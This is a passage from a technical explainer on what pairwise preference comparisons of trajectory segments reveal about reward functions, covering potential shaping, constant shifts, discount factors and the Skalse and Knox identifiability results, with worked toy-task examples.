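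P = 1 / (1 + exp(−βR(s, a, s′)))

Solving for the reward gives

R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) ln[P / (1 − P)]

In the three-state task with β = 1, the model gives a probability of 0.269 that a person prefers A→B to an empty segment. The log-odds of that preference are ln(0.269/0.731) = −1, which is the original reward for A→B. After shaping with Φ(B) = 3, the probability is 0.881 and the log-odds are ln(0.881/0.119) = 2, which is the shaped reward.

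The same calculation works for every possible transition, so segment comparisons identify the reward for all of them. They do not identify the rewards for impossible transitions, such as a direct move from A to G, which has probability zero whatever the agent does. No segment contains such a transition, and no agent in this task can collect the reward for it.

Exact choice probabilities also reveal S′-redistribution. Before the change, each outcome of the jump from B has a 27 per cent chance of being preferred to an empty segment. Afterwards, the chance is 73 per cent for landing in G and 5 per cent for landing in A.

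### Comparing complete trajectories

People could also compare complete trajectories from the possible start states. Skalse and colleagues proved that these comparisons identify reward up to k-initial potential shaping and changes to the rewards of transitions the agent cannot reach from any start state. Shaping with a potential of k at every start state lowers every return by k, so it leaves the comparisons unchanged. The harder part of the proof is to show that no other reward changes do, except those to unreachable transitions.

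Suppose that R and R′ give the same choice probabilities. They then give the same difference in return between any two complete trajectories, so the gap G − G′ has the same value, k, for all of them. Let ζ be a segment of n steps from a start state to some state s, and let ξ be any trajectory that continues from s. The return of the combined trajectory is G(ζ) + γⁿG(ξ) under R and G′(ζ) + γⁿG′(ξ) under R′. Setting the difference between these equal to k and rearranging gives

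G(ξ) − G′(ξ) = [k − G(ζ) + G′(ζ)] / γⁿ

The right-hand side does not depend on what the agent does after s, and the left-hand side does not depend on how the agent reached s. The gap is therefore a function of s alone, Φ(s).

Now let ξ begin with the transition (s, a, s′) and continue with ξ′. Its return is R(s, a, s′) + γG(ξ′) under R and R′(s, a, s′) + γG′(ξ′) under R′. Subtracting the second from the first gives

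Φ(s) = R(s, a, s′) − R′(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′)

This rearranges to R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so the two reward functions differ by potential shaping. At a start state, ζ can be empty, which gives Φ(s) = k. At a terminal state, both returns are zero, so Φ(s) = 0.

If every episode begins in the same state, every potential is k-initial. Comparisons of complete episodes then contain no information about the potential, although they still reveal how reward is split among next states. In the three-state task, a person who compares only complete episodes from A could not distinguish the original reward from the one shaped with Φ(B) = 3. Comparing segments of those episodes would reveal the difference, because some segments end in B.

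It also matters whether people compare trajectories from different start states. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study comparisons in which both options share a context, and note that adding a constant to Bradley–Terry scores doesn't change any probability. If both trajectories in a pair always begin in the same state, that state is the context, and the returns from each start state can shift by a different constant. The potential can then take any values at the start states, so no potential shaping changes the choice probabilities.

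The table summarises these results for unlimited data and a known β.

| Data source | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that takes every optimal action with positive probability | All changes that keep the same optimal actions |
| A Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy policy | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Trajectories sampled from a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy policy | Potential shaping, S′-redistribution and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
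| The exact returns of complete trajectories from start states | Potential shaping with a potential of zero at every start state, and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Choice probabilities between complete trajectories from start states | k-initial potential shaping and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Choice probabilities between segments of every length, including zero | The rewards of impossible transitions |

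Segment comparisons reveal the potential component of the reward and how the reward is divided among next states, neither of which a Boltzmann-rational policy reveals. That division matters if the transition probabilities later change. Compared with an optimal policy, segment comparisons also reveal the scale of the reward. A Boltzmann-rational policy reveals the scale too, since doubling all rewards makes mistakes rarer. In both cases, the learner needs β to determine the scale.

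### How much depends on the choice model

Skalse and colleagues stress that recovering exact differences in return from choice probabilities depends heavily on the precise form of the noise. With many other kinds of noise, the size of the differences could not be recovered. Noiseless comparisons, for example, reveal only the ranking of trajectories by return.

In a finite dataset, small differences in return are easier to measure than large ones. If 100 people compare A→B with an empty segment at β = 1, the standard error of the estimated reward is about 0.23. But if two segments differ by 6 in partial return, each person picks the better one with probability 0.9975, so there is a 78 per cent chance that all 100 agree, in which case the best-fitting difference in return is infinite.

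A wrong value of β does little damage if it is the same for all pairs, because it only rescales the estimated rewards. The problem is worse if people respond more strongly to reward in some comparisons than in others. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies people with limited attention and default preferences, for example for familiar formats or concise answers. Without further restrictions, the same choice probabilities are consistent with many combinations of reward, attention and defaults. Log-odds of 1 could come from a reward difference of 1 with full attention, from a difference of 2 with half as much attention, or from no difference in reward and a default that favours one option.

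One can test part of the model on the data. If comparisons connect all the segments in a dataset, Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. For example, if the log-odds of preferring σ₁ to σ₂ and σ₂ to σ₃ are both 1, the log-odds of preferring σ₃ to σ₁ must be −2. Passing this test doesn't show that the scores measure reward, since, as *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out, a systematic preference for concise answers also passes it. Under the partial-return model, scores should also add up over steps. If there is no discounting and an empty segment has a score of zero, the score of A→B→G should be the sum of the scores of A→B and B→G.

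Fitting a Bradley–Terry model still produces scores when the choices fail the cycle test. Pukdee and colleagues proved that minimising the cross-entropy loss finds the Bradley–Terry model whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, measured by average Kullback–Leibler divergence. Pairs that occur more often in the data get more weight in this average, so the fitted reward depends on which comparisons the designer collects.

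### Empty segments in practice

Nobody asks labellers to compare a video clip with nothing, and it is not obvious what such a question would mean to them. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that people judge a segment by its partial return plus the future reward they expect from its last state. In this model, an empty segment is worth the expected future reward, V(s), of the state s where it is located. Preferring (s, a, s′) to an empty segment at s then has log-odds of

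β[R(s, a, s′) + V(s′) − V(s)]

A learner that used the partial-return model would mistake the whole bracketed expression for the reward. This expression is the true reward plus undiscounted potential shaping, with the person's expectations as the potential. In the three-state task, a person with accurate expectations would be equally likely to choose A→B or simply being in A, because −1 + (−1) − (−2) = 0. The learner would infer a reward of 0 for the step, when its true reward is −1.

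If the empty segment were instead located in B, where the step ends, the expected future reward would be the same on both sides, and the log-odds would be βR(s, a, s′). At β = 1, the person would prefer A→B with probability 0.269, which gives the correct reward of −1. Under the partial-return model, the two questions have the same answer because every empty segment is worth zero.

A more natural alternative is to compare a segment σ of n steps with the same segment followed by one more transition, x. Under the partial-return model, the shared steps cancel, and the log-odds of preferring the longer segment are βγⁿR(x). For example, A→B→G differs from A→B only by the step B→G. With β = 1 and no discounting, the probability of preferring the longer segment is 0.269 under the original reward and 0.018 after shaping with Φ(B) = 3. A dataset that covers all segments of n and n + 1 steps therefore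 determines the reward of every transition that can follow n earlier steps.

### Segments of equal length

Most preference datasets do not contain such pairs, because the two segments usually have the same length. According to *SP3O* (2026), most work on learning from preferences assumes that people compare the undiscounted returns of two segments of equal length. The preference-learning method in *PAWS* (2026) uses fixed-length segments because reliable preferences over long trajectories are hard to get. Skalse and colleagues left for future work the question of what happens when segments must have a minimum or maximum length.

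The case of equal lengths is simple enough to work out directly. Let D = R′ − R be the change in the reward of each transition. For a segment with transitions x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the partial return changes by

D(x₁) + γD(x₂) + … + γⁿ⁻¹D(xₙ)

with γ = 1 if people do not discount. The log-odds between two segments change by β times the difference between their sums. All the choice probabilities therefore stay the same exactly when this sum has the same value, c, for every possible n-step segment.

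With n = 1, D(x) = c for every possible transition, so one-step comparisons identify reward up to a constant added to every transition. Apart from this constant, they fix everything that comparisons with an empty segment would fix, including the potential.

Two longer segments that differ only in their last step have equal sums of D only if D is the same for both last steps, which start in the same state. So if some segment of n − 1 steps leads to a state, D cannot depend on the action taken there or on the next state. Equal-length comparisons therefore still determine how reward differs between actions in the same state, and between the next states an action can lead to. The remaining ambiguity is a number added to the reward of every transition out of a state, and this number may vary from state to state.

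Comparing a segment with the one that starts a step later limits this ambiguity further. Without discounting, the sums of D over x₁, …, xₙ and x₂, …, xₙ₊₁ are equal only if D(x₁) = D(xₙ₊₁), so D must repeat every n steps along any path. In the three-state task, the agent can move from B to A and then stay in A for n steps, so D is the same for B→A and A→A. Since D depends only on where a transition starts, it is also the same for B→G and A→B. In this task, undiscounted comparisons of any fixed length therefore leave only a constant undetermined.

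The result is different in a task where two states, X and Y, always alternate. If n is even, every n-step segment contains n/2 moves from X to Y and n/2 moves from Y to X. Without discounting, all segments have the same partial return, so every choice probability is 1/2 whatever the two rewards are. For example, adding 5 to the reward for X→Y and subtracting 5 from the reward for Y→X changes no choice probability. This is potential shaping with γ = 1, Φ(X) = 0 and Φ(Y) = 5. If n is odd, a segment from X has one extra X→Y move, and a segment from Y has one extra Y→X move. The same change then alters the probability of choosing one over the other, and the rewards are determined up to a constant added to both.

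The same problem can occur in a two-player, turn-based board game. If all the clips have an even number of moves and people do not discount, adding 5 to the reward for every move by White and subtracting 5 from the reward for every move by Black does not change any comparison between clips.

If the agent can get from any state to any other, undiscounted n-step comparisons leave gcd(n, p) numbers undetermined, where p is the greatest common divisor (gcd) of the lengths of all possible loops. This is because D must have the same value at states that are n steps apart, and moving n steps at a time divides the states into gcd(n, p) separate groups. In the alternating task, p = 2, so an even n leaves two numbers undetermined and an odd n leaves one. If the agent can ever stay in a state for one step, p = 1 and only a constant is undetermined.

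Discounting removes this dependence on n. Sliding the segment forward now gives

D(x₁) = (1 − γ)c + γⁿD(xₙ₊₁)

Setting D equal to a constant d everywhere solves this equation if d = c(1 − γ)/(1 − γⁿ). Subtracting d from both sides gives

D(x₁) − d = γⁿ[D(xₙ₊₁) − d]

If D(x₁) differed from d, the difference would grow by a factor of 1/γⁿ every n steps. This is impossible on an infinite path, because there are only finitely many transitions and D is therefore bounded. So in tasks that never end, discounted comparisons of any fixed length leave only an additive constant undetermined. Adding a constant in these tasks is a form of potential shaping, because a potential of k in every state adds (γ − 1)k to every reward.

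Terminal states can also determine the constant. Suppose segments may continue after the agent reaches the exit, G, and the learner knows that steps there earn no reward. A segment that lies entirely in G then has a partial return of zero, like an empty segment. Comparing B→G→G with G→G→G therefore gives the reward for B→G. Comparing A→B→G with G→G→G gives the total reward for both moves, from which the reward for A→B follows. Working backwards this way determines the reward of every step after which the agent can still reach the exit.

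### Later results

Later papers have answered the question for some kinds of equal-length data. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider tasks in which every episode has the same length and people compare whole episodes. Building on the theorem about complete trajectories, they conclude that choice probabilities determine the return of every episode up to a shared constant. This is enough to determine the optimal policy, even though the rewards of individual states may remain uncertain, because adding the same number to every return doesn't change how policies rank.

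Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, study comparisons between all sequences of H state-action pairs, where a pair's reward may depend on the step at which it occurs. They note that adding the same constant to every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Adding a different constant at each step also leaves them unchanged, since every sequence contains exactly one pair per step. No other change does, because comparing two sequences that differ in only one pair would reveal any difference in D between two pairs at the same step.

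This result is so strong because the comparisons include impossible sequences, such as one in which a robot is at the door at one step and on the roof at the next. When people compare only possible segments, the environment restricts which pairs can follow each other, which is why their choices don't reveal a potential in the alternating task.

Drago and colleagues also explain why they assume that a trajectory's value is a sum of rewards. If people could value each trajectory arbitrarily, a learner would need to include every trajectory in at least one comparison. With 3 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, there are about 60 million trajectories, but a learner that assumes a sum has only 60 rewards to estimate.

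Some learners also model reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, describe the usual condition for identifying the weights. The vectors of differences in feature totals between pairs of trajectories must span the whole feature space. If they do, and there is a single objective, the weights are uniquely determined under the Bradley–Terry model. The condition fails for segments of equal length if a feature has the same value on every step, because its total is then the same for all of them.

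The condition also gives a check on a particular dataset when there are no such features and each transition has its own reward. Each pair of segments gives one row of a matrix, which lists the difference between the two segments in how often each transition occurs, with the counts discounted if people discount. The number of undetermined rewards is the number of possible transitions minus the rank of the matrix, which is its number of independent rows. The three-state task without the jump has four possible transitions outside the exit. One-step comparisons give a matrix of rank 3, so only the constant is undetermined. In the alternating task with an even n and no discounting, every row is zero, so both rewards are undetermined.

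The leftover constant can matter in tasks where the agent's choices affect how long an episode lasts, because adding a constant to every step's reward can change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues constructed examples of this for segments of any fixed length. In the experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), reward functions fitted with the partial-return model led to near-optimal behaviour more often when segment pairs that reduce the ambiguity about this constant were added to the training data.

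## Reward changes that leave preferences alone but alter the best policy

Some reward changes leave preferences between segments unchanged but alter the optimal policy, which is the opposite of what potential shaping does. In the three-state task, adding 2 to the reward for every move does not change the preference between two segments with the same number of moves, because both totals rise by the same amount. But the reward for a move between A and B rises from -1 to 1, so the agent does best by going back and forth between them forever.

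So neither class of changes contains the other. Shaping with Φ(B) = 3 preserves the optimal policy but changes preferences, while adding 2 preserves these preferences but changes the optimal policy. Adding 0.5 preserves both in this task, because every move still has a negative reward.

For someone who only wants a good policy, the reward changes that can't be detected from preferences are the more serious problem. That person can find a good policy without knowing the potential, but needs to know whether a move's reward is −1 or +1.

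Knox and colleagues formalized this concern by defining when a preference model is identifiable. In their definition, the model labels every pair of n-step segments in a task infinitely often. The model is identifiable if, for every task and every segment length n, all reward functions and discount factors that best fit these labels give the same set of optimal policies as the true ones. They proved that the partial-return model can fail to be identifiable when comparisons are noiseless, when episodes can vary in length, or when segments have only one step.

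### A gamble

Their first example is an episode that ends after a single choice between a safe action, which gives a reward of 0, and a risky action, which gives 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is worth 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 on average, so it is best. If the higher reward were 9 instead of 11, the risky action would be worth −0.5 and the safe one would be best.

A labeller comparing segments in this task sees only three outcomes: the win, the safe result and the loss. With noiseless comparisons, the labeller prefers the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss, whether the reward for the win is 11 or 9. A learner that infers a reward of 9 when the true reward is 11 therefore fits unlimited data perfectly but still chooses the wrong action.

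In utility theory, noiseless comparisons of outcomes reveal an ordinal utility function, which only ranks the outcomes. Choosing between risky actions requires a cardinal utility function, which also measures how far apart they are. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that one can obtain it from preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. If the labeller compares the safe result with gambles at various odds, they are indifferent at a 10/21 chance of winning (about 48 per cent) when the win pays 11, and at a 10/19 chance (about 53 per cent) when it pays 9. Skalse and colleagues applied the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to lotteries over complete trajectories and found that preferences between them identify reward up to k-initial potential shaping, multiplication by a positive constant and changes to unreachable transitions, none of which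 affects the best policy from the start states.

Random mistakes can also provide the missing information. Under the partial-return model with β = 0.1, the labeller prefers the win to the safe result 75 per cent of the time if the win is worth 11 and 71 per cent if it is worth 9. About 500 comparisons would separate these frequencies by two standard errors. With β = 1, the labeller picks the safe result about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and once in 8,000 if it is worth 9. Telling these apart would take tens of thousands of comparisons, so the more accurate labeller is much less informative here.

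Under the regret model, by contrast, preferences depend on the decision rather than its result, so a noiseless labeller's preferences reveal the best action. If the win gives a reward above 10, taking the risk is the right decision, and the labeller prefers even the loss to the safe result. If the win gives a reward below 10, the labeller prefers the safe result even to the win.

### How much the noise model contributes

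To infer the size of a reward difference from choice frequencies, we need to know how mistakes depend on that difference. One common argument for the exponential formula in the partial-return model assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the relative probability of choosing one option over another doesn't depend on which other options are available. With three or more options, this condition and some further assumptions lead to the exponential formula. But *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) points out that the condition does not force that formula when there are only two options, as in most preference datasets.

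The formula used to convert preference frequencies into rewards can change the best action. Suppose a gamble wins one time in three, and people prefer the win to the safe result 95 per cent of the time and the safe result to the loss 80 per cent of the time. With the safe result set to 0, the partial-return model with β = 1 gives rewards of ln 19 = 2.94 for the win and −ln 4 = −1.39 for the loss. The gamble is then worth about 0.06 on average, so the agent should take it. Under another common assumption, that mistakes come from normally distributed noise, the same frequencies give rewards of 1.64 and −0.84, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The gamble is then worth about −0.01 on average, so the agent should decline it.

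People who choose between language models face a similar problem, because one model may be better on some prompts and worse on others. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm can always select the most preferred model from a given set if it only has data on which of two answers won each comparison. In the paper's example, one prompt is a critical medical question on which the model must not invent facts. The list of wins doesn't show how much more this prompt matters than the others.

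### Routes longer than a segment

Noiseless comparisons can also fail in tasks with no randomness. In Knox and colleagues' second example, the agent can exit immediately at a large penalty or move to a neighbouring state and exit from there. Every move except the immediate exit has the same reward, x.

Suppose the penalty is −10 and there is no discounting. The detour takes two steps with reward x each, so its return is 2x. If x = −4, the detour is best, with a return of −8, but if x = −6, its return is −12 and the immediate exit is best. A labeller who compares single steps gives the same answers in both cases, because −4 and −6 are both better than −10.

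Two-step segments would solve the problem in this task, because the whole detour would fit into one segment. Adding another state to the detour brings the problem back. The three-step detour has a return of −9 with x = −3, which makes it the best path, and −12 with x = −4, which does not. Two steps of the detour total −6 or −8, both better than −10, so the ranking of two-step segments is again the same for both values of x. The construction works for any fixed segment length, since one can always make the detour one step longer than a segment.

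A labeller who compares segments of every length would compare the two complete routes and reveal which is better. Longer segments don't help with the gamble, because the agent plays only once. If it played two rounds, a segment with one win and one loss would total 11 − 10 = 1, and the labeller would prefer it to two safe results. If the reward for a win were 9, the total would be −1 and the labeller would prefer the two safe results.

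### Bounds on what a ranking leaves open

How much we can learn about the reward from a noiseless ranking therefore depends on the task. Skalse and colleagues proved bounds for a labeller who ranks all possible segments of every length, including the empty segment. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant never changes this ranking, so the ranking never determines the reward's scale. Apart from the rewards of impossible transitions, the ranking always determines the reward at least up to what they call a zero-preserving monotonic transformation, which is any change that keeps the order of the transition rewards, including ties, and keeps zero rewards at zero.

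The upper bound follows from very short segments. Comparing single transitions shows the order of their rewards, and comparing a single transition with the empty segment shows whether its reward is positive, negative or zero. Any reward change that alters this order or one of these signs also alters the ranking of segments.

Both bounds are tight, as two small tasks demonstrate:

- One task has a single state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice has a discounted return of 1 + γ, exactly the same as taking the second action once. Any other reward function with the same ranking must keep this tie, so the ratio of the rewards is fixed and only the scale is undetermined.
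- The other task has one transition with a positive reward, after which the agent stays in a state with zero reward forever. The ranking is the same whether the positive reward is 1 or 1,000.

Changing the win from 11 to 9 is a zero-preserving monotonic transformation because the loss stays negative, the safe result stays at zero and the win stays positive. Such transformations can change which policies are optimal, so Skalse and colleagues conclude that in some tasks noiseless segment comparisons are not sufficient for finding an optimal policy.

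Adding 2 to the reward for every move in the three-state task is not a zero-preserving monotonic transformation, because it turns rewards of −1 into rewards of 1. Even without noise, a labeller who could compare one of these moves with the empty segment would switch from preferring the empty segment to preferring the move.

Less is known about which reward changes preserve noiseless rankings of complete trajectories. Skalse and colleagues proved that k-initial potential shaping, positive scaling and changes to unreachable transitions preserve them. They also noted that other changes do so in at least some tasks, and they left the exact set as an open problem.

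### Adding a constant to every reward

The second failure that Knox and colleagues describe occurs even when labellers' random mistakes exactly match the partial-return model. Adding a constant c to every reward raises the partial returns of two equally long segments by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same.

A constant added to the reward at every step does not cancel out when comparing episodes of different lengths. Knox and colleagues call a task a variable-horizon task if trajectories of different lengths are possible from at least one state. Tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal are usually of this kind. Their example is a small grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. Adding 2 to the reward at each step makes it +1, and every optimal policy then avoids the goal, but preferences between segments of equal length do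 not change.

A shift in the other direction can make immediate failure the best outcome for an agent. Suppose a goal is 20 steps away, with a reward of −1 for each of the first 19 steps and 50 for the last, so reaching it has a return of 31. A failure that ends the episode is one step away and has a reward of −50. Subtracting 5 from every reward lowers the return for reaching the goal to −69 but the return for immediate failure only to −55, so the agent now does best by failing immediately.

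Frye and Feige (2019) had already pointed out in *Parenting* that comparisons of equally long clips leave such a shift undetermined, and that the shift can change what an agent learns. They avoided the problem by training the policy directly on the preferences, without fitting a reward function first.

Most learning algorithms end up with a particular constant, but the preferences don't determine it. Knox and colleagues list several techniques that set the constant, including normalising the rewards and penalising large ones. They criticise earlier papers for not discussing the assumptions about the person's aims behind these choices.

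Choosing the constant that makes the average reward zero can be harmful in the three-state task. The task's four moves have rewards of −1, −1, −1 and −2, which average −1.25. Adding 1.25 to each gives 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.75, and the agent then does best by moving between A and B forever. A very small penalty on the sum of the squared rewards would select the same constant, because that sum is smallest when the average is zero.

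### When the constant is harmless

In a discounted task that never ends, adding c to every reward raises every return by c/(1 − γ). With c = 2 and γ = 0.9, all returns rise by 20, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The change is potential shaping with Φ(s) = −c/(1 − γ) in every state.

This no longer works if the task has an exit, because the potential must be zero there. Setting Φ to −c/(1 − γ) in all other states still adds c to every step that stays outside the exit, but it adds c/(1 − γ) to the step that enters the exit. Adding only c to that last step, as a constant shift does, gives the agent less than shaping would. The shortfall is

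c/(1 − γ) − c = γc/(1 − γ)

Since shaping has no effect on the best policy, adding c to every step affects the best policy in the same way as giving the agent a penalty of γc/(1 − γ) for ending the episode. With c = 2 and γ = 0.9, the penalty is 18. In the three-state task, going from B to the exit originally gives a reward of −1, while moving between A and B forever has a discounted return of −10. The penalty lowers the return from leaving to −19, so the agent stays. If c is less than 1, the penalty is less than 9 and leaving is still best. A negative c acts as a bonus for ending the episode, which is why it can make early failure attractive.

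Adding a constant c to the reward at every step also leaves the best policy unchanged if all episodes have the same number of steps, because every policy then gains the same amount. More generally, this holds if all possible trajectories from a given state have the same length, even if that length differs between states. Episodes can also end at random, as long as the agent cannot influence when. For example, if each step has a 5 per cent chance of being the last, the expected length is 20 steps, so without discounting every policy gains 20c on average.

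Researchers who infer people's preferences from their travel face the same restriction. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of this work, states that constant shifts in reward are harmless only when the horizon is fixed or episode length is otherwise controlled.

Many reward-learning experiments use a fixed horizon. Christiano and colleagues, for example, removed variable-length episodes in 2017 so that the agent could not learn what to do from how an episode ended. Knox and colleagues suspect that fixed horizons are common partly because the partial-return model performs poorly in variable-horizon tasks.

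The documentation of imitation, a software library for reward learning and imitation learning, gives another reason. In CartPole, an episode ends when a pole falls over, and in MountainCar, it ends when a car reaches the top of a mountain. A constant positive reward is enough to teach an agent to keep the pole up, and a constant negative reward is enough to teach it to reach the top. An algorithm that favours the right sign can therefore look better than it is. The documentation cites an imitation-learning algorithm, GAIL, that reached a third of expert performance without seeing any demonstrations. By default, the library stops with an error if a user tries to train certain algorithms, including the method of Christiano and colleagues, in a variable-horizon task.

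A fixed horizon makes the constant harmless in the experiment but does not determine its value. If someone later uses the fitted reward in a task where the agent can end the episode, the constant can change which policy is best.

### Steps after the end of an episode

Comparing segments of different lengths determines the constant c added to every reward. If the segments have m and n steps, adding c changes the undiscounted difference between their partial returns by (m − n)c. Under the partial-return model, this changes the log-odds of the preference by β(m − n)c. The simplest case is comparing a single step with an empty segment, where m = 1 and n = 0.

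Preferences between equally long segments can also determine the constant if some of the segments continue past the end of the episode, where the designer fixes the reward at zero. Knox and colleagues explain in their later paper on optimal advantage that these steps after the end turn a variable-horizon task into one that continues forever.

In the three-state task, for example, B→G→G contains one move and a step in the exit, and A→B→G contains two moves. Their partial returns are −1 and −2, so the model with β = 1 gives a 73 per cent chance that a person prefers B→G→G. If every move earned 2 more, the partial returns would be 1 and 2, and the chance would fall to 27 per cent. Pairs whose segments contain the same number of steps before the end would still provide no information about the constant.

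Knox and colleagues call this remedy imperfect because the designer chooses the zero instead of learning it from the preferences. People may not value the time after an episode at zero. If finishing frees a robot for other useful work, for example, they may count each later step as worth 1. A learner that fixes these steps at zero must then lower every other reward by 1 to match people's choices. The result is acceptable if the designer also wants to count the later work. If only the episode should count, the agent will have too strong an incentive to finish.

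### One-step segments and the discount factor

In the third failure, a learner that doesn't know the discount factor γ can't find it from comparisons of one-step segments, however many there are and whatever noise they contain. The partial return of a one-step segment is the reward of its single transition, so it doesn't depend on γ.

Different discount factors can lead to different optimal policies. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 and finish, or walk for three steps with rewards of 0, 0 and 2. The long route has a discounted return of 2γ², which is 1.62 when γ = 0.9 and 0.72 when γ = 0.6. The long route is therefore better in the first case, and the immediate reward is better in the second. One-step comparisons can reveal all the rewards in this task, but the learner still can't tell which route to take without knowing γ.

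Longer segments can help if people discount future rewards the way the agent is supposed to. Suppose they compare the long route with the short one followed by two zero-reward steps. At β = 1, they prefer the long route 65 per cent of the time if γ = 0.9 and 43 per cent if γ = 0.6. But if people add up the rewards in a segment without discounting, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, they prefer the long route 73 per cent of the time whatever the agent's discount factor.

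Knox and colleagues address the problem with one-step data by giving the learner the discount factor along with the preferences. They note that the most prominent applications to language models use one-step segments. The regret model avoids this problem because even a single action's optimal advantage depends on the discounted value of what can follow, so different discount factors generally lead to different preferences.

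### Reconciling the two sets of theorems

Skalse and colleagues conclude that segment comparisons with Boltzmann noise are enough to find an optimal policy, but Knox and colleagues prove that the partial-return model, which describes the same kind of choice, is not identifiable. Both results are correct, and they don't conflict because they concern different data and different standards of success.

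| | Skalse and colleagues | Knox and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Segments compared | All lengths, including zero | One fixed length |
| Discount factor | Known and strictly between 0 and 1 | Unknown |
| Noise | Separate theorems for Boltzmann noise and for no noise | Counterexamples without noise, and others that also hold with it |
| Standard of success | Finding every reward function that remains possible, then checking whether all of them lead to the same optimal policies | Always recovering the true set of optimal policies, in every task and for every segment length |
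| Result for the partial-return model | Sufficient for optimal policies with Boltzmann noise, but not always without it | Not identifiable |

The two papers agree that, with noiseless comparisons, a learner may not be able to tell from a ranking of outcomes whether a gamble is worth taking. They disagree about Boltzmann noise only because they give their learners different information. If the discount factor is known and segments can have any length, a learner can calculate each transition's reward by comparing the transition with an empty segment, which rules out an added constant. If all segments must have the same length, the learner cannot use the empty segment, and the constant can be undetermined.

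Knox and colleagues also point out that Skalse and colleagues set all rewards after termination to zero, the same assumption that Knox and colleagues make in their remedy. Skalse and colleagues do not discuss how this assumption relates to the constant.

Knox and colleagues require a model to recover only the optimal policies, which is easier than recovering the reward because many reward functions share the same optimal policies. But the model must succeed in every task and for every segment length, so it fails if there is a single counterexample. A model that fails can still work well in a particular task.

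In a discounted task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward does not change the best policy. Comparisons of equally long segments leave only this constant undetermined if people choose with Boltzmann noise, the discount factor and the noise parameter β are known, and people discount rewards in the same way as the agent.

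## Whether the extra detail about reward matters

Segment comparisons can reveal the potential and how an action's reward is split among the states it can lead to, but a Boltzmann-rational expert's behaviour can't reveal either. This information doesn't help to find an optimal policy in the environment that produced the data. It can matter when an engineer uses the learned reward in another environment, for example to train a real robot with a reward learned in a simulator.

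### The potential in a new environment

A wrong potential doesn't change which policies are optimal in a new environment if the discount factor stays the same, because the 1999 proof holds for any transition probabilities. The proof requires a reward that can depend on the next state.

Some researchers assume that reward depends only on the current state and action. Such a reward function can include only the shaping term's average over next states, γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), which depends on the transition probabilities.

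For example, suppose the three-state task has no discounting and includes the jump from B, which gives a reward of −1 and lands in G or A with equal probability. Let the potential Φ be 10 at A and zero elsewhere. The stored reward for the jump is then −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4. If the jump lands in G 60 per cent of the time in the new environment, the correct average is −1 + 0.4 × 10 = 3, so the stored reward is too high by 1. Under the original rewards, jumping is worth −1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −1.8 and walking to G is worth −1. The error is larger than this gap of 0.8, so the agent now jumps.

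### A change of discount factor

The potential also matters if the discount factor changes, even when the reward can depend on the next state. An expert may be less patient than the agent that learns from it, for instance. Suppose the learned reward contains shaping with discount factor γ, and an engineer uses it to train an agent with discount factor γ′. The learned reward can be rewritten as

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [R(s, a, s′) + γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − γ′)Φ(s′)

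The part in square brackets is potential shaping for the new discount factor, so it does not change which policies are optimal. The leftover term, (γ − γ′)Φ(s′), is added to the agent's reward each time it enters s′, and no later term cancels it. If the potential is the same in every state of a task that never ends, the leftover term is constant and does not affect the optimal policy. Otherwise, it can make the agent seek out some states and avoid others.

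*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with an agent that can go from s₀ to s₂ directly or through s₁. Suppose the direct step earns 1, and the two steps of the detour earn 0 and 2. The detour is worth 1.8 when the discount factor is γ = 0.9 and 1.6 when it is γ′ = 0.8, so it is better than the direct step in both cases. Shaping with γ and Φ(s₁) = −10 changes the detour's rewards to −9 and 12. Discounted with γ, the detour is still worth −9 + 0.9 × 12 = 1.8. Discounted with γ′, it is worth only −9 + 0.8 × 12 = 0.6, so the agent takes the direct step.

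A smaller change of discount factor needs a larger potential to have this effect. If γ′ were 0.899, Φ(s₁) would have to be below −798. But behaviour doesn't limit how large the potential can be. Skalse and Abate proved that data that potential shaping doesn't change cannot guarantee an optimal policy under any other discount factor, however close, provided that in at least one state the agent's action affects where it goes next. This is a worst-case result. A learning algorithm that favours simple or small rewards might never choose a potential of −798, and Skalse and Abate note that guarantees with high probability may be possible if the true reward is also likely to be simple.

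Segment comparisons would distinguish the shaped reward from the original in this example. In the partial-return model with β = 1, a person prefers the first step of the detour to the direct step 27 per cent of the time under the original reward and 0.005 per cent of the time under the shaped one. A learner that recovers the original reward from these comparisons can use it with any discount factor. But if people also count the reward they expect after a segment, the same learner will infer a wrong potential, which can lead to a wrong policy when the discount factor changes.

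### How reward is split among next states

How reward is split among next states matters as soon as the transition probabilities change. Let R₁ be any reward function, let τ₁ and τ₂ be the transition probabilities of the old and new environments, and choose any number L(s, a) for each state-action pair. Skalse and colleagues proved that some S′-redistribution of R₁ under τ₁ has expected reward L(s, a) under τ₂ for every pair whose transition probabilities differ between the two environments.

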